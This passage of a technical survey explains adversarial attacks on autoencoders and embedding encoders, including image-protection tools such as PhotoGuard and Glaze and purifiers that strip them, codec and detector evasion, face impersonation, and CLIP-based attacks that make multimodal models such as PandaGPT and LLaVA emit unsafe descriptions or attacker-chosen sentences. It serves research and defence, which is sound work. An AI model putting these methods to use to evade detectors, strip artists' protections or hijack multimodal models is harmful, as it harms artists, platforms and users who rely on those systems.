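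The comparison probably doesn't show the full vulnerability. An adaptive attack optimised for each image could do more damage than a universal one. The rival attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been, because the best attack on an undefended model isn't always the best one against HMC.

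## Attacks on image generators, codecs and detectors built on autoencoders

Autoencoders are also parts of larger systems. Image generators edit pictures in an autoencoder's latent space, and some new image formats store a latent code instead of pixels. Some detectors look for faulty products or computer-generated pictures by measuring how well an autoencoder reconstructs each image. A small change to the input can disrupt all of these systems, but the attacker's goal is different for each.

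### Spoiling an edit by attacking the encoder

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. To edit a photograph, it encodes the photograph as a latent code, adds noise to the code and removes the noise over many steps while following a text prompt. The decoder then turns the finished code into a picture. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from such edits, writes this process as $g(f_{\text{enc}}(x))$, where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder and $g$ is everything after it. A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduces to a code of 16,384 numbers. If an attack changes this code, the model bases its edit on a code that no longer matches the original photograph.

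Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, used this weakness to protect photographs. Their tool, PhotoGuard, lets the owner of a photograph perturb it before posting it online, so that a stranger can't easily make a convincing fake from it. Technically, the owner is the attacker and the stranger's image generator is the target.

PhotoGuard's encoder attack is a targeted latent attack with a fixed budget:

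$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f_{\text{enc}}(x+\delta) - z_t\|_2^2$$

The target $z_t$ can be the code of a plain grey image. The tool encodes the grey image once and then runs the projected attack loop for 200 signed steps. On the 0 to 255 scale, each step changes every pixel by 2 levels, and the budget is 16 levels. A pixel can reach the edge of its allowed range in 8 steps, so most of the steps are left for corrections. The attack can start from the unaltered photograph because its code is far from the grey image's, so the gradient isn't zero.

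The encoder attack doesn't change the text prompt. In one example, an image of two men watching tennis is edited with the prompt "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the model still draws two men in wedding suits, but with visible flaws. Salman and colleagues therefore also tried a diffusion attack, an output attack that steers the finished edit towards a grey image or random noise. This removed the suits as well. The diffusion attack is much harder to compute because the gradient has to pass through every noise-removal step. That took more memory than their 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so they used only a few of the steps to compute the gradient.

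To measure the effect, they made 60 edits of various photographs and compared each edit of a perturbed photograph with the same edit of the original. Lower similarity (SSIM and PSNR) and a higher FID mean the perturbation changed the edit more.

| Perturbation | SSIM | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.75 | 19.2 dB | 82.6 |
| Encoder attack | 0.58 | 14.9 dB | 130.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 0.50 | 13.6 dB | 167.6 |

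Both attacks changed the edits more than random noise of the same strength did. But edits evidently vary a good deal even when nobody attacks the encoder. Salman and colleagues describe the edits under random noise as almost identical to the normal ones, yet those edits had a PSNR of 19.2 dB, which corresponds to a typical difference of 28 levels per pixel value. Any difference also counts as a success under these scores, even a convincing wedding picture with a different background. The published examples do look spoiled, but the researchers searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the untouched photograph, then used the same seed on the perturbed one. A determined forger would try several seeds on the perturbed photograph and keep the best result.

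### Glaze, Mist and the imitation of artists

Someone who wants to imitate a painter can fine-tune a generator on the painter's work, which means continuing its training on a small set of pictures. To protect the painter, the perturbation has to disrupt this training, not just a single edit.

*Glaze* (2023) describes the best-known tool for this purpose, which its makers released as a free application in March 2023. As the survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) explains, Glaze starts by making a copy of the artwork in another style. It then perturbs the original so that its representation resembles the copy's. With $\phi$ for a feature extractor, such as the generator's encoder, and $x_s$ for the restyled copy, the aim is roughly

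$$\min_{\delta} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_s)\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta) \le p$$

An oil portrait might end up with features close to those of a cubist painting. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to associate the painter's name with the wrong style. The limit on the change to each picture is set in LPIPS, so it doesn't cap the change to any one pixel.

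Mist combines an attack on the encoder with an attack on the denoising network, and both use a target image. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts the main tools by what they attack, and notes that people also use Mist, which was designed to prevent the copying of art, against malicious edits. EditShield uses no target image and pushes the code as far as possible from the original's. Nightshade, from the team behind Glaze, is more aggressive and aims to damage models that train on its pictures, which match their captions to a human viewer but have the features of something else.

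The Glaze paper acknowledges two limits. An imitator can train on older works that the artist published without protection, and perturbations made today may not work on future models.

### Removing the protection

Someone who attacks a classifier usually knows it and acts last, but an artist has to act before the imitators do. Once a picture is online, imitators can process it however they like and can wait for better tools.

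Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a picture might defeat PhotoGuard, and suggested optimising the perturbation to withstand such changes. They also proposed that the companies that develop the generators provide the protection tool and train future models to respond to its perturbations. This would keep the protection working on new models, but only if their developers cooperate.

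The warning soon proved correct for JPEG compression. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that compressing a photograph protected by the encoder attack lets a forger edit it while keeping its original subject. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 40 and a pattern's strength is 83, which rounds to 80. A perturbation that raises the strength to 93 disappears, because 93 also rounds to 80. A perturbation that raises it to 103 survives and grows, because 103 rounds to 120.

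A larger perturbation is therefore more likely to survive, but *DCT-Shield* points out that it also makes the protected picture noisy. That paper instead proposes perturbing the picture in the frequency domain, where JPEG does its rounding. This may help against JPEG, but the perturbation may not survive other kinds of processing.

Purification tools go further and try to recover the unprotected picture. Several of them rely on autoencoders or diffusion models themselves:

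- **IMPRESS** looks for a picture that resembles the protected one but stays the same when the generator's autoencoder rebuilds it. A protected picture has a code that belongs to some other image, so its reconstruction doesn't match it, and this mismatch gives the perturbation away.
- **DiffPure** adds noise to the picture and lets a diffusion model remove it, together with the perturbation.
- **GLEAN**, described in *GLEAN* (2024), tries to isolate the perturbation and remove it without passing the picture through a latent diffusion model.
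- **LightShed**, from 2025, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it maps the picture to a latent representation that suppresses the subject and amplifies regular perturbation patterns. It also gives a score for whether the picture has protection at all.

When thousands of pictures carry perturbations from the same popular tool, a network can learn what those perturbations have in common. LightShed exploits this general weakness to estimate the perturbation in a picture and subtract it. An imperfect estimate can still remove most of the perturbation. If a pixel has changed by 8 levels and LightShed estimates 7, subtracting the estimate leaves a change of only 1 level.

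Hönig and colleagues (2024) tested Mist, Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth, which targets a particular fine-tuning method. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They gave Mist and Anti-DreamBooth a budget of 8 levels, the same as in Mist's own evaluation. They couldn't set an equal budget for Glaze, because the program is closed and offers only three strengths, and its makers declined to share a version with finer control, so they used the highest strength. The pictures from Glaze looked no more perturbed to them than the others, so Glaze may have had a slightly smaller budget.

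The makers of Glaze have disputed some of these attacks and adapted to others. Their original tests indicated that Glaze survives simple smoothing of the pixels. They answered IMPRESS in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), after the IMPRESS team had given them its code. According to *GLEAN*, they also released statements on DiffPure and on noisy upscaling (adding noise to a picture, then enlarging it with a model that removes the noise). *GLEAN* also reports that they released version 2.1 of Glaze, which they say better resists such attacks. An update protects only pictures that artists process after its release, and anyone who saved earlier versions of the pictures can still use them.

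On balance, the evidence favours people who remove protection. The PhotoGuard paper claims only to make misuse harder. That may hold for a forger who doesn't know that a picture is protected, but the claim weakens as more free removal tools appear.

*MIRAGE*, one of the newest papers, notes that most of the powerful image editors are available only through online services, so the owner of a photograph can't compute gradients through their encoders. It aims for "false moderation", as its subtitle says, which would make the service refuse the picture as if it broke the rules. If this works, it no longer matters what the autoencoder does with the photograph.

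### Ruining a picture or inflating its file

A learned image codec compresses pictures with an autoencoder. The encoder computes a latent code, rounds each number in it, and stores the rounded code in as few bits as possible. The decoder then rebuilds the picture from the stored code. JPEG AI, the first international standard for learned image codecs, will make them more common, and because the standard is published, every attacker has white-box access.

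Training a codec balances two costs:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_j \log_2 p(\hat{z}_j)}_{\text{size in bits}} \; + \; \lambda \, \underbrace{d(x, \hat{x})}_{\text{distortion}}$$

Here $\hat{z}_j$ is a rounded number from the code, $p$ is the probability that the codec assigns to it, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Likely values take fewer bits. A number with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, while one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. An attacker can target either term.

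A quality attack raises the distortion, as output attacks on VAEs do. A size attack pushes the numbers in the code towards values to which the codec assigns low probability, so the file grows even if the picture still looks fine. *MALICE* (2022) studied size attacks and explains that an attacker could fill a service's storage or use up its bandwidth by uploading many such pictures. The rounding step has no useful gradient for either attack, but an attacker can replace it with the smooth substitute that codecs need during training.

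The attack loop needs hardly any changes. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) repeats signed gradient steps of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a budget of 7/255. A pixel needs about 275 steps to change by that much. The published algorithm stops once the perturbation exceeds the budget, instead of projecting it back. If the budget limits the largest change to any pixel, the attack ends as soon as one pixel exceeds it, even if most of the others could still change further. Clipping would let the attack continue and probably do more damage.

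#### How bad it gets

Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, attacked five codecs on the 24 photographs of the Kodak test set, using 400 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels. Under the attack on image quality, the average PSNR was 9.9 dB, or a typical error of 82 levels. The perturbation itself was at most 16 levels, so the codecs magnified it about fivefold.

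Under the size attack, the files averaged 18 bits per pixel. An uncompressed colour picture takes 24. For comparison, a Kodak photograph at 0.5 bits per pixel, a normal rate for such codecs, takes about 25 kilobytes, and at 18 bits per pixel it takes about 885. (The sizes are estimates, because some of the attacked files would have taken too long to encode.)

Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, built the broadest comparison so far, with 10 types of codec in 47 variants, eight attacks and six attack objectives. The full set of experiments took about 25,000 hours of computing on graphics cards. They score damage in two ways, using an image-quality measure such as VMAF, which Netflix developed and which runs up to 100. With $V(a,b)$ for the quality of $b$ compared with $a$, and $C(x)$ for the codec's reconstruction of $x$, the scores are

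$$\Delta = V(x, x') - V(C(x), C(x')), \qquad \delta_V = V(x, C(x)) - V(x', C(x'))$$

The first score is positive if the codec enlarges the difference the attacker made. If the altered picture scores 95 against the original and the two reconstructions score 55 against each other, $\Delta$ is 40. The second score measures how much worse the codec reproduces an attacked picture than a clean one. The table gives averages over all attacks that maximised the distance between a picture and its own reconstruction.

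| Codec | $\Delta$ | $\delta_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| MBT-2018 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Ballé and colleagues (hyperprior) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| JPEG AI, high operating point | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 |

The three codecs at the bottom use generative models. CDC has a diffusion model as its decoder, HiFiC is trained against a discriminator network, and QRes-VAE is a hierarchical VAE. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that a small change can shift the whole latent code of such a model, whereas the other codecs work more locally. Larger models were also more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and damage. The generative codecs tend to be large, so the effects of size and generative design are hard to separate.

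Other conclusions depend on the measure of damage. By structural similarity, the same attacks gave a negative $\Delta$ for most of the codecs, which means that these codecs reduced the attacker's change. Only the generative codecs and a few variants of others enlarged it. Bychkov and colleagues also conclude that within a family of codecs, the variants that compress most are the most robust. Their VMAF scores support this for one of the codecs by Cheng and colleagues, where $\Delta$ rises from 3.9 for the smallest files to 26.7 for the largest, but contradict it for a version of MBT-2018, where $\Delta$ falls from 8.5 to 3.9.

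A codec can also resist one kind of attack but not the other. MBT-2018 did best against quality attacks, but its family was the most vulnerable to size attacks. Two standard black-box attacks caused negligible damage even with 10,000 queries per picture. However, perturbations computed on one version of a codec often worked on versions with other compression rates.

#### A signed step in defence

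A codec has an advantage over a classifier, because the correct output is simply the input. Whoever compresses the picture can check the reconstruction before sending the file, as the sender of the kitten picture could have done. Liang and colleagues turn this check into a defence that works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel (about 10 levels) to the received picture.
2. Encode and decode the result, and compute a loss that combines the file size with the difference between the reconstruction and the received picture.
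3. Take one signed step of 0.04 that lowers this loss, and clip the total change to 0.04.
4. Store the new code if its loss is lower than that of the received picture, and otherwise store the original code.

The defence is a sign-gradient attack in reverse. Liang and colleagues argue that it works in a single step because the harmful inputs form thin, curved regions that are hard to follow but easy to leave.

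They tested the defence without the final check and against attackers who knew about it. The average PSNR under the quality attack rose from 9.9 to 24.6 dB. Changing every pixel by 16 levels gives a PSNR of 24.0 dB on its own, so if they measured against the clean picture, the codec caused hardly any of the damage. Size attacks remained a problem. The average fell from 18 to 11.8 bits per pixel, but much of that drop came from one codec, which fell from 14.3 to 1.1. The other four still averaged about 14.5.

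These attacks may not have been the strongest possible. Each step was 1/400 of the budget, so a pixel that moved the wrong way a quarter of the time covered only half the allowed distance. Liang and colleagues also don't mention averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise. One of their two attacks computes a nearly complete gradient through the defence, while the other treats the defence as if it left the picture unchanged. This simpler attack did slightly more damage on both measures, which weakly suggests that the fuller gradient wasn't working well.

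### Making an abnormal input look normal

A factory can detect faulty parts with an autoencoder trained on pictures of flawless ones. The autoencoder has not learned to reproduce scratches, so it reconstructs a scratched part without the scratch, and the difference between the picture and the reconstruction is large. The system raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold. The same method works for other data, such as network traffic or sensor readings.

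Someone who wants a faulty part to pass inspection has to lower the reconstruction error:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|x' - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x'))\|_2^2, \qquad x' = x + \delta$$

This reverses the aim of a maximum-damage attack, and it is usually harder. Almost any wrong code will produce a bad reconstruction, but only a few codes will produce a good one. The gradient shows what the attacker can do. With $r$ for the difference between the picture and its reconstruction, and $M = J_{\text{dec}} J_{\text{enc}}$ for the combined Jacobian, it is

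$$2\,(I - M)^\top r$$

If the autoencoder ignores the scratch completely, $M^\top r$ is zero and the gradient is $2r$. The attack then fades the scratch out of the picture. If the autoencoder responds to the scratch at all, the attack can also push the code towards one that reproduces the scratch.

Under an L-infinity budget, fading should work less well on small, sharp faults than on faint, widespread ones. Suppose that a part has a slightly wrong colour, which gives a 784-pixel picture an error of 0.05 at every pixel. The L2 norm of the error is 1.4. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, the attacker has to halve the error, which takes a change of 0.025 per pixel. A scratch that covers 22 pixels, with an error of 0.3 at each, has about the same norm, but halving it by fading takes a change of 0.15 per scratched pixel, six times as much. An attacker who can get the autoencoder to reproduce the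 scratch may avoid this difficulty.

Attacks with other aims can make pictures more anomalous under the VAE, as happened when Kuzina and colleagues steered the codes of faces towards those of other faces. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to include the error in the loss.

Liang and colleagues' defence gives indirect evidence that a small change to an input can lower its reconstruction error. In one test, an attack with a budget of 0.1 had made three codecs reconstruct a completely different scene. The defence, which the attacker hadn't anticipated, took a single signed step on the altered input and raised the PSNR from 13.0 to 21.7 dB on one codec, from 15.7 to 24.4 on another and from 12.6 to 24.0 on the third. Random noise alone raised it to 19.1, 21.5 and 16.5. A single step may not be enough to make an inspection system reproduce a scratch, however, because the system never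 learned to do so, whereas these codecs can reproduce almost any photograph and failed only because of the attack.

### Making a generated image look real

Detectors of generated images take a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image was generated, so an attacker has to raise the error to evade them. The error is low because the image's latent code came from the generator, whose autoencoder can usually reconstruct the image closely.

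Demchenko and colleagues tested their latent and pixel attacks on three detectors that need no training of their own. AEROBLADE uses the LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction. HFI computes the same distance for a blurred copy and subtracts it:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, \hat{x}) - \mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{\text{blur}}, \hat{x}_{\text{blur}})$$

This removes the error that comes from simple areas such as a clear sky and leaves mainly the error from fine detail. RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy, because rotation makes a generated image harder to rebuild but hardly affects a real one.

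Each detector can use several autoencoders and keep the lowest error, since the generator that made the image is unknown at detection time. The attacker normally knows which generator was used and, if the model is open, has its autoencoder. White-box access is therefore the natural assumption, even if the attacker has never seen the detector.

The test used 300 images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux and 100 real photographs. The attack perturbed only the generated images, with budgets from 1 to 10 levels, and all three detectors then classified the same perturbed images. RDD withstood slightly larger perturbations than HFI, and HFI larger ones than AEROBLADE, but all three generally did no better than chance at 3 or 4 levels.

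Perturbations made for one autoencoder also worked when the detector used another. This helps the attacker because the detector uses the lowest error from its set of autoencoders, so an attack has to raise the error for all of them. Detectors that used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder kept the best scores, whichever autoencoder the attacker targeted.

JPEG compression, which undid PhotoGuard's encoder attack, helped much less here. Light compression improved detection a little because it damaged the perturbation. Stronger compression made the detectors worse again because it also makes real and generated images harder to tell apart. An attacker who only needs a higher error can succeed even if compression removes part of the perturbation, whereas PhotoGuard has to keep the code close to that of a grey image.

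The attack may leave detectable traces. RDD has an optional second score, which measures how well the generator's noise-removal network handles the code. On 100 Midjourney images, this score was nearly useless without an attack but improved as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved the images away from what the generator normally produces. Including the score made the latent attack considerably less effective but helped much less against the pixel attack. Neither attack was optimized against this score, so an adaptive attack might evade it.

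Maximising the error is a crude way to imitate a photograph because the error can overshoot that of real photographs. When the detector's AUROC falls below 0.5, it tends to rate the attacked images as more real than actual photographs, and a defender who expected this could also flag unusually high errors. An attacker could avoid this by stopping once the error matched that of a typical photograph, which should also take a smaller perturbation.

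### What counts as success

The table shows that the same kind of perturbation can succeed in one system and fail in another. The budgets are from the experiments described here and use the 0 to 255 scale.

| Use | Aim | Measure of success | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting pictures from a generator | A useless edit or a failed imitation | Difference from a normal edit, or people's judgement | 16 (PhotoGuard), 8 (Mist) |
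| Attacking a codec | A ruined picture or a huge file | PSNR or VMAF, or bits per pixel | 16 |
| Evading anomaly detection | An error below the alarm threshold | Share of abnormal inputs that pass | Depends on the fault |
| Passing a generated image as real | An error as high as a photograph's | AUROC of the detector | 3 to 4 |

The budgets can't be used to rank the systems by robustness, because the systems fail in different ways. A detector fails once the errors of real and generated images overlap, and a small shift can be enough if they were already close. A codec has no such threshold, so the damage grows with the budget and users have to decide how much they can accept.

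These attacks also differ in how long they must keep working. A size attack on a codec succeeds as soon as the server stores the file, and an attack on a detector needs to get a faulty part through inspection only once. A perturbation that protects a painting must withstand every removal tool and every new generator for as long as copies remain online, so it can work at first and still fail a year later.

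## Attacks on encoders used without a decoder

Many systems have an encoder but no decoder. A face recognition system compares the encoder's output for a new photograph with stored outputs, and an image search engine looks for stored pictures with similar outputs. A chatbot that accepts pictures passes the encoder's output to a language model. None of these systems produces a reconstruction, so researchers have to measure an attack's damage by its effect on the task, such as how often the system admits the wrong person or describes something that isn't in the picture.

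Researchers call the vector that such an encoder outputs an embedding. It plays the part of a latent code, but training arranges embeddings so that related inputs lie close together, and they don't need to hold enough detail to rebuild the input. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2 \, \|v\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are 5 apart.

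### Impersonating a face

Early attacks on embeddings targeted face recognition. The VGG Face network labels a photograph as one of the 2,622 people in its training set. A practical system has to recognise other people too, so it drops the network's final layer and uses the previous layer's activations as an embedding. It averages the embeddings of several photographs of a person to get a template, and accepts a new photograph if its embedding is close enough to the template.

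Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, asked whether a system that compares embeddings with stored templates is harder to fool than the full network. Their attack, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), reduces the squared distance between the attacker's embedding and the target's template. This is Sabour and colleagues' feature matching with a simpler optimiser. At each step, LOTS scales the gradient so that the largest pixel change is one grey level. The other pixels change in proportion to their gradient entries, unlike in a signed attack. LOTS stops when the system accepts the photograph as a match for the target.

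Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs of 12 people to try to make face recognition systems mistake each person for every other person in the dataset. About 98% of the attempts on the full network succeeded within 500 steps, as did all the attempts on systems that compared embeddings by Euclidean or cosine distance. The changes to the photographs were also slightly less visible in the attacks on embeddings, especially with cosine distance, which was more accurate at recognising faces.

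A likely reason is that the full network accepts an impostor only if the target's score is higher than those of all 2,621 other people, while a comparison system accepts any face within a fixed distance of the template. Rozsa and colleagues set that distance so that one stranger in a thousand would pass without any attack. At that rate, an unaltered face compared with 2,622 templates would match two or three of them by chance. The researchers expect LOTS to work with stricter limits too, but perhaps with visible changes.

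The gap of about 2 percentage points is also weak evidence that the full network is more robust in general. The failures involved mostly the same 41 to 45 targets for every attacker, and Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising those people in the first place.

These figures describe one network from the mid-2010s and are weak evidence about current face recognition. Later attacks use the same idea of steering an embedding to a chosen point, and apply it to encoders that handle text and sound as well as images.

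### Disrupting features without a target

An attack that changes a classifier's label can leave most of the network's features intact. *FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) showed this by reconstructing pictures from the internal activations of attacked images. After a PGD attack on the label, the reconstructions still looked much like the original picture, so another system that used the same features might still work.

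Their Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) needs neither a label nor a target. At each position in a layer, it splits the activations of the clean image into those above and those below the average there. It assumes that the high ones support the network's current interpretation, and tries to shrink them while enlarging the low ones. For one layer, the attacker maximises

$$\log \|a_{\text{low}}\|_2 - \log \|a_{\text{high}}\|_2$$

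and the full attack adds up this quantity over the layers. Suppose the activations at one position are $(4, 3, 1, 0)$, with an average of 2. The high pair has a norm of 5 and the low pair a norm of 1, so the value is $-1.61$. If the attack changes the activations to $(1, 0, 3, 4)$, the value rises to $1.61$.

Because of the logarithms, multiplying all the activations in a layer by 10 doesn't change FDA's objective, so layers with large activations can't dominate the sum as they can in GRILL. FDA can also start from the clean image, unlike a maximum-damage attack, because its objective doesn't measure the distance from that image.

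Ganeshan and colleagues tested the attack on Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning program built from an Inception-v3 classifier and trained for two million more steps. The attacker had access only to the original classifier and could change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, over 10 attack steps. The researchers scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

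| Input to the caption program | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 103.2 |
| PGD attack on the classifier's label | 48.0 |
| FDA | 4.9 |
| White noise instead of a picture | 2.8 |

After FDA, the captions were almost as bad as if the captioning model had received no image. An attacker or defender could not have predicted this from the distance between embeddings alone, which was nearly the same for FDA and PGD. On Inception-v3, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between clean and attacked features just before the classifier's final layer was 0.55 for FDA and 0.51 for PGD.

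Here, PGD maximised a loss on the label, so the result doesn't show that FDA is the best attack on features. A PGD attack on the embedding would have been a closer comparison. FDA has since become a standard baseline, and researchers were still comparing new attacks with it in 2026.

### Pictures that match unrelated text or sound

CLIP, introduced in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on 400 million captioned images pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. ImageBind and AudioCLIP extend this approach to sound, and ImageBind also handles thermal images.

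In such a shared space, an attacker can steer a picture towards the embedding of a sentence. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, minimise

$$1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x + \delta),\, f_{\text{text}}(y)\big)$$

with PGD, where $y$ is any text the attacker likes. For an attack on a recording, the sound encoder replaces the image encoder. The target stays fixed throughout, and only the perturbation changes. The attacker doesn't need to know what the embedding is for, because every system that uses it receives the same misleading vector.

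The researchers paired 100 ImageNet pictures with random labels. In ImageBind, the pictures had an average similarity of 0.29 to their correct labels and 0.09 to the random ones. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level raised the similarity to the random label to 0.57, and ImageBind gave 93% of the pictures that label. With changes of up to 16 levels, the similarity reached 0.96 and the attack always succeeded. The attacked picture was then much closer to the label's text than a genuine photograph of what it describes would be. This is possible because training only requires a matching pair to score higher than mismatched ones, so genuine pairs can score far below what an attack can reach.

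The attack worked just as well on audio. ImageBind was not trained on recordings paired with text and links the two only through images, but with a budget of 0.05 the attack made it assign the chosen text label to every test recording. Another test aligned the embeddings of thermal images with the text "A criminal with a gun" and passed them to PandaGPT, a language model that accepts such embeddings. About two thirds of PandaGPT's descriptions then mentioned something unsafe, while none did for the clean images.

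A defender might try to flag high similarities, but an attacker can stop earlier. In a black-box version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues stopped as soon as the classification changed. The average similarity was only 0.26, lower than for a correct label, and 98% of the attacks still succeeded. But when an image generator used the same embeddings, none of its pictures had the target as their most likely class. When the researchers let the attack run on to a similarity of 0.37, 38% of the pictures did. Whether a perturbation succeeds therefore depends on what the embedding is used for.

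Attacks also transferred between related encoders. ImageBind is based on a version of CLIP, and perturbations computed on a similar open model succeeded against it every time. They hardly ever worked on AudioCLIP, which has a different design, until the researchers optimised against both designs at once. The success rate then rose to 90% on a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, but the attacks did not transfer to the finished version. Against Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder whose workings are secret, combining transfer with repeated queries succeeded for 42% of the pictures.

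JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP, but the rates rose to 88% and 94% when the researchers included an approximation of JPEG in the attack. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, instead pass the input through a generative model such as a VAE, draw several versions and combine the results, which reduces the attack's success on ImageBind to almost zero. An attacker can also compute gradients through a VAE, and autoencoders have adversarial inputs of their own, so this defence also needs testing against attacks designed to account for it.

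### Robust fine-tuning of CLIP

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen. LLaVA, for example, connects it to the language model Vicuna. Making the encoder robust can therefore protect the models built on it, provided that the new embeddings stay close enough to the old ones for the language model to use.

This is the aim of FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Robust CLIP*. With $\phi_{\text{org}}$ for the original image encoder and $\phi$ for the copy in training, it solves

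$$\min_{\phi} \sum_i \; \max_{\|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x') - \phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

The inner part of FARE's training is a maximum-damage attack on the embedding, with 10 steps of PGD. The outer part trains the copy to give the attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Matching these fixed embeddings prevents the copy from becoming robust by returning the same vector for every picture, which would make it useless. FARE needs no labels, and its two passes over ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

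An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet images with their class names, which can distort the embeddings of anything outside those classes. Its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the embeddings' lengths, so they can drift during training. LLaVA, however, uses both the length and the direction of each embedding.

FARE limits both problems. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. That can still be enough to change the label when two classes have close similarity scores.

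The table compares encoders trained with budgets of 2 and 4 grey levels. Accuracy is averaged over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning, and the last two columns give the CIDEr scores of LLaVA's captions. The attacks had a budget of 4 levels.

| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
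| TeCoA, budget 2 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE, budget 2 | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, budget 4 | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, budget 4 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE's main advantage is that it loses less performance on clean images. In classification, it isn't clearly more robust than TeCoA. When both are trained on the smaller perturbations, FARE does worse under attack. When both are trained on the larger ones, its half-point lead comes from one two-class dataset of tissue images, where it scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, no better than guessing. Without that dataset, the two methods tie at about 31% under attack.

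The loss of accuracy on clean pictures also varies by dataset. With the larger budget, accuracy rises slightly on CalTech, a collection of object photographs, from 83.3% to 84.7%, but falls from 95.2% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. LLaVA also becomes somewhat more likely to report objects that aren't in the picture.

Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as false financial advice or a link to a website. They tested six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 iterations per attack. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder, and none succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at a budget of 4. However, 150 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and a better attack could succeed more often, so the abstract's claim that such attacks are "no longer possible" is too strong. Attacks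 with only 500 iterations worked much less well even on the original encoder, so a quick test would have made it look safer than it is.

### Staying close to CLIP or starting again

Most follow-up work keeps FARE's approach and adds information from text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the fine-tuning with text descriptions, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to produce the attacked training images. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine a loss like FARE's with one that pulls the attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong one. They argue that FARE only preserves the image embedding, while strong attacks target the link between image and text. They report better robustness than earlier methods in classification,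 captioning and question answering.

FARE also leaves CLIP's text encoder as it was, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the method to that half of the model.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that requiring an encoder to stay close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust it can become. They took encoders that other researchers had trained from the start on attacked images, using web-scale image-text data, and trained LLaVA to work with the new embeddings. Under strong attacks, this approach beat replacement encoders such as FARE by an average of 28 CIDEr points in captioning and 11.7% in question answering.

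The gain is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the requirement, because the new encoders were also trained on far more attacked data. Malik and colleagues found that the kind of pre-training mattered a great deal, and that robust encoders trained only on ImageNet transferred poorly. They also found that adversarial training made a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked images, but helped when the encoder was already robust.

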